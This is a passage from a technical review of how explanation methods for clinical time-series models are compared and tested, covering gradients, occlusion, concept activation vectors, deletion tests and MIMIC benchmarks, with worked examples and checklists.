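Both lines use the same vector ∇h(a_t), which gives the slope of the risk with respect to each unit. The scores differ because the gradient uses u_i, the direction in which the input moves the state now, while the influence uses the CAV, v. The scores agree in general only if u_i and v have the same direction and length. Different directions can also give the same score by coincidence, if they differ only in a way that doesn't affect the risk. To find out whether an input and a concept match, we should therefore compute the cosine of the angle between u_i and v instead of comparing the scores.

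In the two-unit network at hour 4, ∇h is 0.223 × (2, 1) = (0.446, 0.223). A dose of the drug moves the state by (0, 1), which is the CAV, so the drug's gradient and the influence are both 0.223. Creatinine moves the state by (0.048, 0), at right angles to the CAV, and its gradient is 0.446 × 0.048 = 0.021.

The same calculation works for earlier inputs if we replace u_i with the effect that remains in the current state. For the dose in hour 1, this is (0, 0.729). It points along the CAV but is shorter, so the gradient is 0.729 × 0.223 = 0.163. In a trained LSTM or GRU, the remaining effect can also change direction from hour to hour as the units interact. A CAV might then align with the effect of a dose from yesterday but not with that of a dose from the last hour.

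#### The length of the vector

The CAV always has length 1, however strongly the network represents the concept. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) show in *Concept Gradient* how this can distort comparisons between concepts. In their example the output is 0.1 × c0 + c1, so concept c1 has ten times the effect of c0. But the hidden layer stores c0 at a hundredth of its size, so a step of length 1 along c0's CAV changes c0 by 100. The influence scores are therefore 10 for c0 and 1 for c1, which reverses their true order.

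They correct this by measuring the change in output per unit of the concept, which gives the correct 0.1 and 1. If the concept is a linear function of the hidden state, they divide the influence by the length of that function's weight vector. Bai and colleagues found that the choice of measure made little difference in the trained networks they tested. The correction is also hard to apply to a concept such as kidney stress, which has no natural unit.

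#### The direction of a trained CAV

In the two-unit network we can write down the correct CAV, but in a real network we have to estimate it, usually with a linear classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that the classifier's direction can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the state. A classifier is trained to separate two groups as well as possible, so it also uses units unrelated to the concept if they help to cancel noise.

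Suppose r and m tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the drug. A classifier can then detect the drug more accurately by subtracting some of r from m, which tilts its CAV from (0, 1) towards negative r. Because the risk depends more strongly on r than on m, the influence score falls quickly as the tilt grows and becomes negative beyond about 27 degrees, even though every dose raises the risk.

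Pahde and colleagues suggest using the difference between the average states of the two groups instead. They tested this on images with known concepts, such as timestamps added to photographs of skin lesions, and found the true direction by comparing each image with and without the concept. The difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's direction was in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three datasets, but the classifier separated the groups better.

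High classification accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a CAV points in the right direction. Mincu and colleagues used accuracy to decide both whether the network encoded a concept and which CAV to use. The difference of averages includes anything else that differs on average between the groups, so it would still need carefully matched controls.

### The worked example side by side

The table lists the scores for the two-unit network's risk of 0.66 at hour 4. The concept is drug exposure, so the concept scores have no entry for creatinine.

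| Score at hour 4 | Creatinine | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of the hour-4 input | 0.179 | No dose to remove |
| Gradient for the hour-4 input | 0.021 | 0.223 |
| Change in risk from deleting the hour-1 dose | | 0.176 |
| Gradient for the hour-1 input | 0.0020 | 0.163 |
| Concept presence | | 0.60 |
| Concept presence, three-hour lag | | -0.27 |
| Concept influence | | 0.223 |

For creatinine, saturation explains why the occlusion score is more than eight times the gradient.

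The drug's current-hour gradient of 0.223 is for a dose that the patient did not receive at hour 4, so a list restricted to present inputs, like those of Mincu and colleagues, omits it. The concept influence has the same value for the same reason, but the restriction does not apply to it. A doctor who saw both results might conclude that the concept method had detected something that gradients missed, when the only difference is that the list omits absent inputs.

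The deletion result and the hour-1 gradient both measure the effect of the earlier dose, and they nearly agree. Neither of the 0.223 values measures this effect. The two presence scores differ in sign because the drug's effect is still in the state but fading. Both scores are cosines, so they don't measure contributions to the risk.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When the two explanations disagree, the user can first check whether they are comparable. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend confirming that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, comparing their baselines and their rules for absent inputs, and then measuring any error from sampling or approximation. The disagreement is substantive only if all of these match. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which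 the median rank correlation was below 0.5, but argue that much reported disagreement is between methods that compute different quantities.

The 2020 rankings fail this check because occlusion uses a baseline, unlike a plain gradient. For an hourly model, the user should also compare scores for the same prediction time and the same patients, and handle signs and normalisation the same way. If the results still differ, there are six likely causes, each of which can be tested.

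1. Finite or infinitesimal change. Move the reading from its actual value to the baseline in small steps and recompute the risk at each one. If the risk changes in a straight line, the gradient times the distance equals the occlusion score, and the cause lies elsewhere. If the line bends, the two scores should differ. For a presence indicator, which is always 0 or 1, the finite change is the more meaningful score. Concept influence needs the same test, with steps along the CAV. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a high influence score could go with a rise in the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

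2. Current reading or stored history. Delete the input from earlier hours as well, rerun the network from admission, and compare the change in risk with the current-hour occlusion score. If the change is much larger, the hidden state was carrying the information. The delayed-spike simulation of Leung and colleagues is a clear case. Both versions of occlusion failed there, but integrated gradients, which can give scores to earlier steps, did about as well with the delay as without it (AUPRCs of 0.421 and 0.378). The same test would show whether the model in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* had used the earlier readings for which its gradient maps were nearly empty.

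3. Single input or joint pattern. Remove related inputs one at a time, then all together. If the joint change is larger than the sum of the separate changes, the inputs can substitute for one another, as urea and creatinine may. If it is smaller, they work partly in combination. *GRANITE* (2026), which introduces a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, attributes disagreement between feature explanations of the same type to two choices: how to fill in hidden inputs, and how to treat effects that depend on several inputs. Even an input with a simple linear effect can get different scores if it is correlated with others. A concept score can combine many inputs from the start, so the fair comparison is with the occlusion of a whole group, such as all the dialysis entries.

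4. Recorded inputs or unrecorded states. Take the input that defined the concept group, such as the NSAID order, out of each patient's record, rerun the network, and recompute the presence score. If the score collapses, the CAV mostly detects the order. In the two-unit network it falls from 0.60 to 0. If it stays high, the CAV responds to something else, which could be kidney stress or simply a rising creatinine. Replacing the later creatinine results with the patient's earlier ones would help to separate these two possibilities. Either result would be much stronger evidence than the late rise in one patient's presence score.

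5. Presence or influence. Remove the concept from the hidden state and measure how much the risk changes. Schrouff and colleagues do this with their integrated score. If presence is high but the risk hardly changes, the network encodes the concept without using it much for this prediction. If influence is high but the risk hardly changes, there is probably little of the concept to remove. The researchers found an example of the former in a network that recognises pictures of basketball. A classifier could read perceived gender from its last layer with 94% accuracy, and the standard TCAV score was 0.85. Yet the integrated scores for gender were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. They caution that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

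6. Averaging over rare features. Print the number of patients and hours behind each average, then recompute the ranking with a score of 0 for every hour in which the input is absent. An input that falls sharply has large effects but seldom appears. The warming blanket and the nitric oxide readings are obvious candidates. *GARLIC* (2026), which presents an intensive care model that assigns an importance to every observation, reports a similar pattern: signals with fewer observations tend to get disproportionately high importance per observation. Global concept scores need the same check because they often cover a different population. Mincu and colleagues averaged theirs over selected concept and control patients, but averaged the feature scores over the test set.

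Several causes can contribute at once to the gap between feature scores and concept scores. Changing one thing at a time and recomputing both scores after each change shows how much of the gap each cause explains.

### Concepts and features under one measure

These tests explain why two results differ, but not which one describes the model more faithfully. Yeo and colleagues compared their dictionary of learned patterns with feature attribution methods on five models, mostly transformers, trained on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. To compare the two directly, they converted the selected patterns into scores for individual readings. They then replaced the highest-ranked readings with the patient's nearest other value for the same variable. They averaged the resulting change in the prediction over several cut-offs, with a larger change meaning a more faithful ranking.

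| Method | Discrete transformer | Same, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned patterns | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Random ranking | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The learned patterns did best on four of the five models. On STraTS they did much worse than integrated gradients. The researchers attribute this to the way STraTS blends information from different variables, which the dictionary then can't separate. The comparison favors the patterns, because Yeo and colleagues trained the part that selects them to reproduce the model's prediction, which is close to what the test measures. That training doesn't fully explain the patterns' results, though, because a selector they trained the same way on the raw hidden states,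 without the dictionary, scored only 0.038.

WinIT's results show that a clinically sensible ranking may not be the most faithful. WinIT scored lower than integrated gradients on faithfulness for all five models, but for two of them it was the best method at picking out readings that indicate organ failure according to SOFA, a standard severity score.

Yeo and colleagues also had one language model turn the results into written explanations and a second judge them in pairs. Explanations based on learned patterns beat those based on integrated gradients 33 to 15 on reasoning in clinical concepts, 32 to 18 on usefulness in deciding what to do, and 15 to 11, with 24 ties, on faithfulness. The majority votes of four clinicians also favoured the patterns on concepts and usefulness, and were nearly tied on faithfulness. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers removed the clinical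 labels from the patterns, so the preference came mainly from names such as "respiratory failure", which a list of separate readings doesn't supply.

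## Checking feature scores by deletion and by consistency over time

A ranking of inputs can look sensible to a doctor and still have little to do with how the model makes its predictions. For real patients, there is no known correct ranking to compare it with, because nobody knows in advance which readings the network uses. Researchers therefore usually use perturbation, as *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) explains. They change the readings that a method ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. This assumes that the prediction changes a lot when important readings are changed and hardly at all when others are. The most common version is a deletion test.

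### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the area over the curve

Sarpong and Commey credit DeYoung and colleagues with the two standard measures. For a predicted risk F(x) and the k highest-ranked inputs,

comprehensiveness = F(x) - F(x without the top k)

sufficiency = F(x) - F(x with only the top k)

A faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness, because deleting its top inputs lowers the prediction, and sufficiency near 0, because those inputs alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Sufficiency is easy to misread because lower scores are better.

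Both depend on k, so researchers average over several cut-offs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which tests explanations of language models, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of inputs. The average drop is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The curve plots the prediction against the number of inputs removed.

In the two-unit network, four readings affect the hour-4 risk of 0.664: the drug dose in hour 1 and the creatinine results in hours 2, 3 and 4. If we set one of them to 0 and rerun the network from the start, the risk falls by 0.179 for the hour-4 creatinine, 0.176 for the dose, 0.014 for the hour-3 creatinine and 0.002 for the hour-2 creatinine. The table ranks the readings by these falls and gives the total drop in risk as we remove more of them.

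| Readings removed | Highest-ranked first | Average over all orders | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.093 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.351 | 0.217 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.474 | 0.377 | 0.211 |
| AOPC | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

With only the top two readings left in the record, the risk is 0.632, so sufficiency is 0.032.

The middle column gives the AOPC of a ranking that contains no information. It is well above 0 because removing almost anything from a short record changes the predicted risk, so an AOPC means little without a random control. For this reason, *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of document-reading models, computes the curve in all three orders. Conventions for computing AOPC also differ. The formula in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* includes a cut-off of zero inputs, which would lower the first AOPC in the table from 0.33 to 0.25 without changing the ranking.

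A deletion test checks the order of the scores but not their size. Full gradients rank the dose first and the latest creatinine second, and their AOPC is also 0.33. The creatinine gradient is only about an eighth of the dose gradient, although removing either input lowers the risk by nearly the same amount.

The effect of removing a reading also depends on which readings have already been removed. Removing the hour-3 creatinine alone lowers the risk by 0.014, but removing it after the top two readings lowers it by 0.123. A ranking built from single removals can therefore place a reading too low, and the deletion curve reveals this only if someone compares it with curves for other deletion orders.

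### Randomising the model

Another check, which requires no deletion, is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and recompute the scores. If the ranking barely changes, it can't reflect anything the network learned. Hardt and colleagues' odds ratio would fail this check because it is computed without the network. Adebayo and colleagues made the check standard for image saliency maps in 2018.

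A method can pass the randomisation check and still miss relevant inputs. Instantaneous gradients, for example, change with the weights and would normally pass, but they miss a drug from the day before. The check also takes more work if the explainer is itself a trained network. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that the fast version of their method learns from one particular model, so the tester would have to retrain the explainer after randomising the model.

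### A benchmark on MIMIC-IV

Fan and colleagues ran the broadest recent deletion test on hospital records, using the open-source PyHealth library. The tasks were to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each task they trained a recurrent model called StageNet, a transformer, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results, with the time intervals between them.

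They compared six attribution methods with random scores on about 1,000 patients or stays per task. Three of the methods, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, were introduced earlier. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers in a single pass. GIM adjusts the gradients to account for parts of a transformer that compensate when another part changes. The Chefer method weights a model's attention maps by their gradients, so it works only on the two models with attention.

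For each pair of methods, the researchers counted the model-task cases in which one had the higher value of comprehensiveness × (1 - sufficiency).

| Method | Wins against random scores | Wins against integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

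DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than random scores in three of nine cases. A method with an even chance of beating random scores in each case would do so in six or more of nine about a quarter of the time, so these counts give no good reason to trust either method. DeepLIFT did worse only on models with attention, so it may still work on a purely recurrent network.

The counts ignore the size of each win, and the nine cases are not independent, since two of the three models are closely related. The combined score also depends mostly on comprehensiveness. If sufficiency worsens from 0.03 to 0.10, the score falls by only 7%. Fan and colleagues also do not state in the paper what replaces a removed input, and that choice can decide the result.

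The researchers advise against KernelSHAP and LIME because of their running time. Explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality set would take an estimated 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 with LIME. KernelSHAP is therefore too slow for a global ranking, but it takes only about eight seconds per patient, which a doctor could tolerate for a single alert. For a model that makes hourly predictions, explaining every prediction in one patient's week-long stay would take 22 minutes at the same speed.

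Integrated gradients were 36% faster than LIME, and the Chefer method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Adding attention to StageNet did not reduce its AUPRC for predicting mortality (0.696 with attention, 0.687 without), so Fan and colleagues suggest it as a practical way to get explanations that are faithful and quick to compute. Like input-cell attention, this requires training a new network.

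The benchmark tested neither plain gradients nor single-cell occlusion, so it can't show which of the two methods from the 2020 study is more faithful. The nearest indirect evidence is that GIM ranked first only on a model without attention, where it is practically the same as the gradient multiplied by the input.

### Maps that change within five minutes

A deletion test treats each prediction separately. A doctor who watches an hourly score also needs to know whether its explanation will be similar an hour later. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian examined this for a model that predicts circulatory failure, which they define as raised lactate with either low blood pressure or a drug to support the circulation. The model is a small transformer that uses 231 inputs to estimate the risk over the next 12 hours, and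 it updates every five minutes.

A week in intensive care has 2,016 such steps. For every prediction, most attribution methods return a separate map with a score for each input at each step. That comes to nearly a billion scores for one patient. Yadav and Subbian found no clear way to combine these maps. Averaging them would hide when each input mattered, and there are too many to read one by one.

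They applied 14 methods to two patients and compared each patient's maps at two consecutive time steps. The maps from the gradient, occlusion and permutation methods differed sharply between the two steps, although a patient's condition seldom changes much in the five minutes that separate them. Gradient methods gave the highest scores to the current step and scores near zero to earlier steps, which is the fading already described for recurrent networks.

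This evidence comes from two patients, chosen because they had complete records and more than one period of failure, whose maps the researchers judged by eye. They report neither a measure of how much the maps differed nor anything to compare it with, such as the change in the inputs or in the predicted risk. They also describe both pairs of steps as falling during circulatory failure, but the task covers only patients who are not already in failure. If the steps did fall during failure, the maps may explain outputs that the model never learned to get right.

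A sudden change in a map isn't always an error either. A new lactate result can arrive within those five minutes and deserve a high score. Saturation can also cause a sudden change. In the two-unit network, the gradient for the current creatinine falls by four-fifths between hours 3 and 4, while the risk moves only from 0.64 to 0.66. The fall accurately reflects the network, but it would confuse clinicians on a ward. A stable explanation is easier to use, but showing that it is right requires a test against the model.

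### Scores for readings that had not happened yet

Yadav and Subbian also report that the occlusion, ablation and permutation maps for a given step often contain scores influenced by later observations. In their view, the explanation methods therefore violate clinical causality.

By their own account, however, the model can't use later observations. They added a mask to its attention that hides all future steps. If the mask works, changing a later reading leaves the prediction exactly as it was, and its occlusion score is 0. Any other score must come from somewhere else in the procedure, and there are several candidates:

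- The occlusion window may cover several steps at once, so that a later reading shares the score of an earlier one.
- The software may add up the changes in all the model's outputs instead of only the one under study. A reading at 3 p.m. can legitimately affect the prediction at 4 p.m.
- Training features that switch off random units may still be active, so that two runs on the same record give different risks. This would fit the researchers' remark that some of these maps look like random noise.

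The model may also actually use future data. Its design groups consecutive time steps into segments, and a mask that works on whole segments would not hide later steps in the same segment. Yadav and Subbian report no test of this. A test would be worth running because a leak would also inflate the model's accuracy, and its AUPRC was 0.68, compared with 0.35 for the standard transformer. It takes minutes to change all the inputs after a given step and check that the prediction for that step stays identical. A recurrent network that processes data only forwards passes automatically, unless an earlier stage, such as filling gaps in the data, has used later values.

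### Learned masks

As a remedy, Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks, in particular Dynamask and ExtremalMask. A mask assigns each reading a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the reading, 0 substitutes a replacement, and values in between blend the two. Dynamask adjusts an initial mask step by step to keep the prediction the same, give few readings high mask values, and give neighbouring time steps similar mask values. The final mask serves as the importance map. Dynamask uses local replacements, such as a moving average of nearby readings, while ExtremalMask learns the replacements along with the mask.

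For both patients, the masks varied less over time and had higher values shortly before the onset of failure. The researchers take this as support for the approach. But the smoothness comes from the third aim, so the method produces a smooth map whether or not the model's use of the inputs is smooth. The comparison is also uneven because Dynamask returned one map for the whole stay, so there was no second map to compare it with. Because such a mask draws on the whole week, it suits a review after discharge better than a decision during the stay.

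The study did not include a deletion test. Yeo and colleagues ran one on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV as part of their comparison with learned patterns. In their main results, Dynamask scored below integrated gradients on all five models. The table shows the AOPC for both methods under three rules for removing a reading.

| Rule for removing a reading | Method | Discrete transformer | Same, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
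|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's nearest other value (main results) | Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| | Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Median for that variable | Integrated gradients | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.069 | 0.106 |
| | Dynamask | 0.080 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.076 |
| Delete the entry | Integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
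| | Dynamask | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.252 |

Integrated gradients perform best in all ten comparisons under the first two rules, but Dynamask performs best in three of five when the entry is removed entirely. One of the main results is also doubtful, because the summary lists Dynamask at 0.034 on STraTS, while the six detailed results for that model average 0.090. The higher figure would put Dynamask ahead of integrated gradients on STraTS.

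Dynamask may also have done poorly because it is designed for a regular grid with a value in every cell, and Yeo and colleagues had to adapt it to sparse hospital events. They also adapted ExtremalMask, but left it out because it then did no better than random. Dynamask had beaten both FIT and occlusion in the WinIT study, which used a recurrent network and a regular grid. But for sparse records like those in the 2020 study, there is so far little reason to prefer a mask.

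Among the other existing methods, temporal saliency rescaling (0.037 to 0.071) scored slightly higher than integrated gradients on every model in the main results. It rescales gradient scores first by time step and then by input. FIT (0.011 to 0.022) and TimeSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP for sequences (0.009 to 0.029), scored much lower.

### How the removal rule changes the ranking

The three rules remove different information. Deleting an entry hides both the result and the fact that staff ran the test. Replacing the result with the median hides the result but leaves the record that the test was run. Replacing it with the patient's nearest other value may hide very little, since two potassium results a few hours apart are often almost the same. For a model that responds strongly to presence indicators, as the 2020 model seems to, deletion could give a very different ranking from the other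 two rules.

The rule for replacing deleted readings can also favour methods that resemble it. Yeo and colleagues tried two baselines for integrated gradients and kept the median because it gave better deletion scores. When the deletion test also replaces readings with the median, integrated gradients beat even the learned patterns on four of the five models.

Menadjiev and colleagues tested this problem. Their method, GRAIL, divides a signal into meaningful regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and estimates each region's contribution by replacing it with a newly generated, realistic one. They scored GRAIL and 12 other methods under two removal rules. One regenerates the region much as GRAIL does, and the other splices in a replacement that need not look realistic. Each method's score is the correlation between the importance it gives each region and the change in the model's output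 when that region is removed. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means that removing the regions rated more important tends to change the output less. The table shows four of the methods on simulated signals and on real heartbeats from electrocardiograms. WindowSHAP computes SHAP scores for stretches of time.

| Method | Simulated, regenerated | Simulated, spliced | Heartbeats, regenerated | Heartbeats, spliced |
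|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | -0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Integrated gradients | -0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |
| Dynamask | -0.114 | 0.083 | 0.616 | 0.366 |
| WindowSHAP, variable windows | -0.268 | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.517 |

On the simulated signals, changing the rule reverses the order of these four methods. GRAIL is best and integrated gradients are worst when the test regenerates regions, and they swap places when it splices them. On heartbeats, Dynamask beats integrated gradients under one rule and loses to them under the other, so a paper that reported only one column could recommend either method.

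Menadjiev and colleagues argue that GRAIL's advantage on heartbeats is real because it stays close to its rivals even under the spliced rule. That overstates GRAIL's performance, since eight of the 12 other methods score higher under that rule. Regeneration doesn't settle which rule is right either, because the researchers found that their generator's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate, so its replacements are not reliably typical of real signals. They tested only 30 simulated signals and 100 heartbeats, and a dense electrical trace has little in common with a sparse hospital chart. However, the choice of rule also affects the MIMIC results above. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which ranks image regions, uses two kinds of perturbation because earlier work had found deletion scores sensitive to such choices.

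### A checklist for testing feature scores

The cheapest checks come first, since a failure there makes the later ones pointless.

1. **Look for leaks.** Change every input after the prediction time and rerun the model with all random elements switched off. If the prediction moves at all, repair the model before explaining it.
2. **Randomise the weights.** Recompute the scores on the randomised model, and reject any method whose ranking stays much the same.
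3. **Define removal for each type of input.** To remove a laboratory test, set its value and its presence indicator to 0 together. Then rerun a recurrent network from admission, or the hidden state will retain the deleted reading.
4. **Choose at least two replacement rules in advance.** Include one that doesn't match the baseline of any method under test. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) offers one model for this, with three rules: zeros, a uniform value and the average from the training data. If two methods swap places between rules, treat the comparison as undecided.
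5. **Delete in ranked, random and reversed order.** Use several cut-offs, and report comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately, with error ranges across patients. State whether rises and falls in risk cancel out in the average.
6. **Repeat the test on simulated records with a known answer.** Include an effect that appears several steps after its cause, because a method that scores only the current hour will miss it.
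7. **Compare maps for consecutive hours in many patients.** For every large jump, look for a new reading, a change in risk or a saturated unit. If there is none, run the method twice on the same record, since methods that rely on random sampling can disagree with themselves.

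## Checking concept results for sampling error, confounding and retraining

A concept can pass the permutation test in the 2020 study and still be unreliable. The test can't show whether a different set of example patients would give the same CAV, whether the CAV represents the concept it is named after, or whether a retrained network would give the same result.

### Sampling: redraw the example patients

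A different sample of controls moves the boundary between the groups, which changes the direction of the CAV and every score computed from it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that a user may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. A score of 0.7 suggests that the concept raises the prediction, while 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

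Under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV provably falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random controls, so doubling the controls halves the variance. Experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-text models, using between 10 and 300 controls, confirmed the rule. The variance of the influence score for a single input follows the same rule because the score is a linear function of the CAV.

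The proof treats the concept examples as fixed. This suits image research, where a concept may have only about 50 labelled photographs but random photographs are almost unlimited. In a hospital, the choice of concept patients also introduces error. If the CAV is the difference between the two group averages, its variance is the sum of a term from each group. The NSAID difference CAV used 65 patients per group. If the two groups are about equally varied, even an unlimited supply of controls would only halve the variance, and any further reduction would need more NSAID patients. Sampling several hours of data from each patient adds little, so N should be the number of patients.

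An analyst can check for sampling error by refitting the CAV on perhaps 100 samples of whole patients, each drawn at random with replacement. The analyst then compares the CAVs by cosine similarity and records the influence score each one gives for the prediction in question. If the sign of the score keeps changing from one CAV to another, the original sample is too small to show whether the concept raises or lowers the risk. Mincu and colleagues had already fitted 100 resampled classifiers for their permutation test, so this check would have taken little extra computation.

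### Replacing the all-or-nothing count

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the standard TCAV score, the share of examples with a positive influence, often levels off as N grows. They attribute this to borderline examples. If a concept's true influence on an example is close to zero, a slight change in the CAV's direction can flip the sign of the influence score, which switches the example's contribution to the TCAV score between 0 and 1. A more precise CAV makes the influence score smaller, but its sign stays random. Averaging over many examples doesn't solve this, because they all share one CAV and their contributions can switch together.

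Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace each all-or-nothing vote with a gradual one:

vote = Φ(κ × S / τ)

S is the influence score for one example, and τ is its standard error, or how much S would vary between CAVs from different samples. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant κ sets how sharply the vote changes. The class score is the average vote.

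Suppose a patient's influence score is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04. The standard method counts this as a vote of 1. With κ = 1, the new method counts it as Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If another sample gave a score of -0.02, the standard vote would drop from 1 to 0, while the new one would drop only to 0.31. A score of 0.20 with the same standard error counts as 1 under the standard method and almost exactly 1 under the new one.

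The researchers recommend two values of κ. With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the true influence is positive, if the sampling error is normally distributed and both signs were equally plausible beforehand. With κ = 1/√(s-1), the new score matches the expected result of an older method, which splits the examples into s batches, fits a CAV to each and averages the TCAV scores. In their theory, the new score's variance is about a third lower than the older method's.

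The two papers give conflicting advice on splitting the data. For a stable CAV, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many controls as possible in one run and taking the difference of averages, which needs little computation. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend several runs with fewer controls each. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches make each CAV noisier and pull the average score towards 0.5. They recommend fitting one CAV to all the data and using gradual votes. This seems better for clinical concepts, since splitting 65 NSAID patients into five batches would leave 13 in each.

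Neither approach corrects a CAV that points in the wrong direction. Schnoor and colleagues tested their approach on bird photographs, where some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV for an attribute can partly encode the species. When they compared the scores with a reference that balanced the species, the error of some gradual scores rose slightly as the sample grew, since there was less random noise to hide the systematic error.

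### Confounding: look for other differences between the groups

Suppose that in the two-unit network the exposed patients also had higher creatinine than the controls. The groups then differ in r as well as in m, and the CAV might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The influence at hour 4 becomes

0.223 × (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.446

This is twice the correct value of 0.223, although a dose of the drug still has the same effect on the risk. More than half of the new score comes from creatinine. A patient with high creatinine who had never received the drug would also get a positive presence score. The sampling check would not reveal the error, because each redraw would give nearly the same wrong direction. The permutation test might be easier to pass, since the groups now differ in two ways.

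*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that using the difference of averages instead doesn't prevent this. The usual remedy is to take all examples from one outcome class, as Mincu and colleagues did for NSAIDs by requiring AKI in both groups.

This remedy may also make the NSAID CAV point partly away from other causes of AKI, such as sepsis. Patients who developed AKI without an NSAID must have had another cause, and those causes are probably more common among them than among the NSAID patients. Mincu and colleagues describe the NSAID CAV as a relative concept that compares NSAIDs with all other factors behind AKI. The weak influence they found could then mean that the network uses information about NSAIDs but treats them as about as harmful as the other causes.

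Matching can remove other differences, but the 2020 list did not include creatinine, blood pressure or other drugs, and every added trait makes close matches harder to find. Mincu and colleagues mention propensity scores as an alternative, which combine many traits into one number, the estimated probability that a patient would receive the drug. Another option is to choose controls who received a different painkiller, such as paracetamol, because they needed pain relief for many of the same reasons.

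One way to check for confounding is to compare the two groups on the main measurements during the hours used for the CAV. If any differ, the next step is to rematch the groups on those measurements, refit the CAV and measure the angle between the old and new CAVs. It also helps to build a second CAV for the suspected confounder and compare it with the first. In the two-unit network, the creatinine direction is (1, 0), and its cosine is 0.6 with the confounded CAV and 0 with the correct one.

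A stricter approach would change only the concept. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) define a concept's causal effect as the change in the prediction when the concept is present rather than absent. They estimate it with a generative model that produces images with and without the concept. Mincu and colleagues considered a similar approach for hospital records but expected such a generator to be hard to train on data with so many inputs.

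### Adjusting the concept until it appears

A researcher who expects the network to encode kidney stress may blame the concept's definition when the first test fails. She can then change the drug list, the time window, the layer or how she builds the CAV, and test again.

The risk of a false positive grows with the number of tests. Trying three ways of building a CAV at each of three layers gives nine tests. If the network doesn't encode the concept at all and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has p below 0.05 is 1 - 0.95⁹, or 37%. Tests on the same patients overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but trying a few changes to the drug list or time window would raise it again.

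The remedy is to write down the definition, the layers and the time window before looking at any results. If the definition has to change, the final test should use patients whose data were not used in earlier attempts, and the report should list every version tried. Mincu and colleagues also suggest using a limited set of concepts that a doctor could act on, such as dehydration. This leaves fewer concepts to try, but each can still be defined in many ways.

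### Entanglement: compare the CAVs with one another

A CAV can also combine two concepts because they occurred together in the network's training data. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement and demonstrate it with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. When triangles were the only red shapes, the two CAVs were somewhat similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost identical.

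In the second version, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of the definition. The network recognised all 2,374 test images of striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use red. This is reasonable, but red could still add to the network's confidence even if the network doesn't need it to recognise striped triangles. CAVs can also encode the absence of something. The CAV for "red" pointed partly away from "blue" and "green", because a shape can have only one colour.

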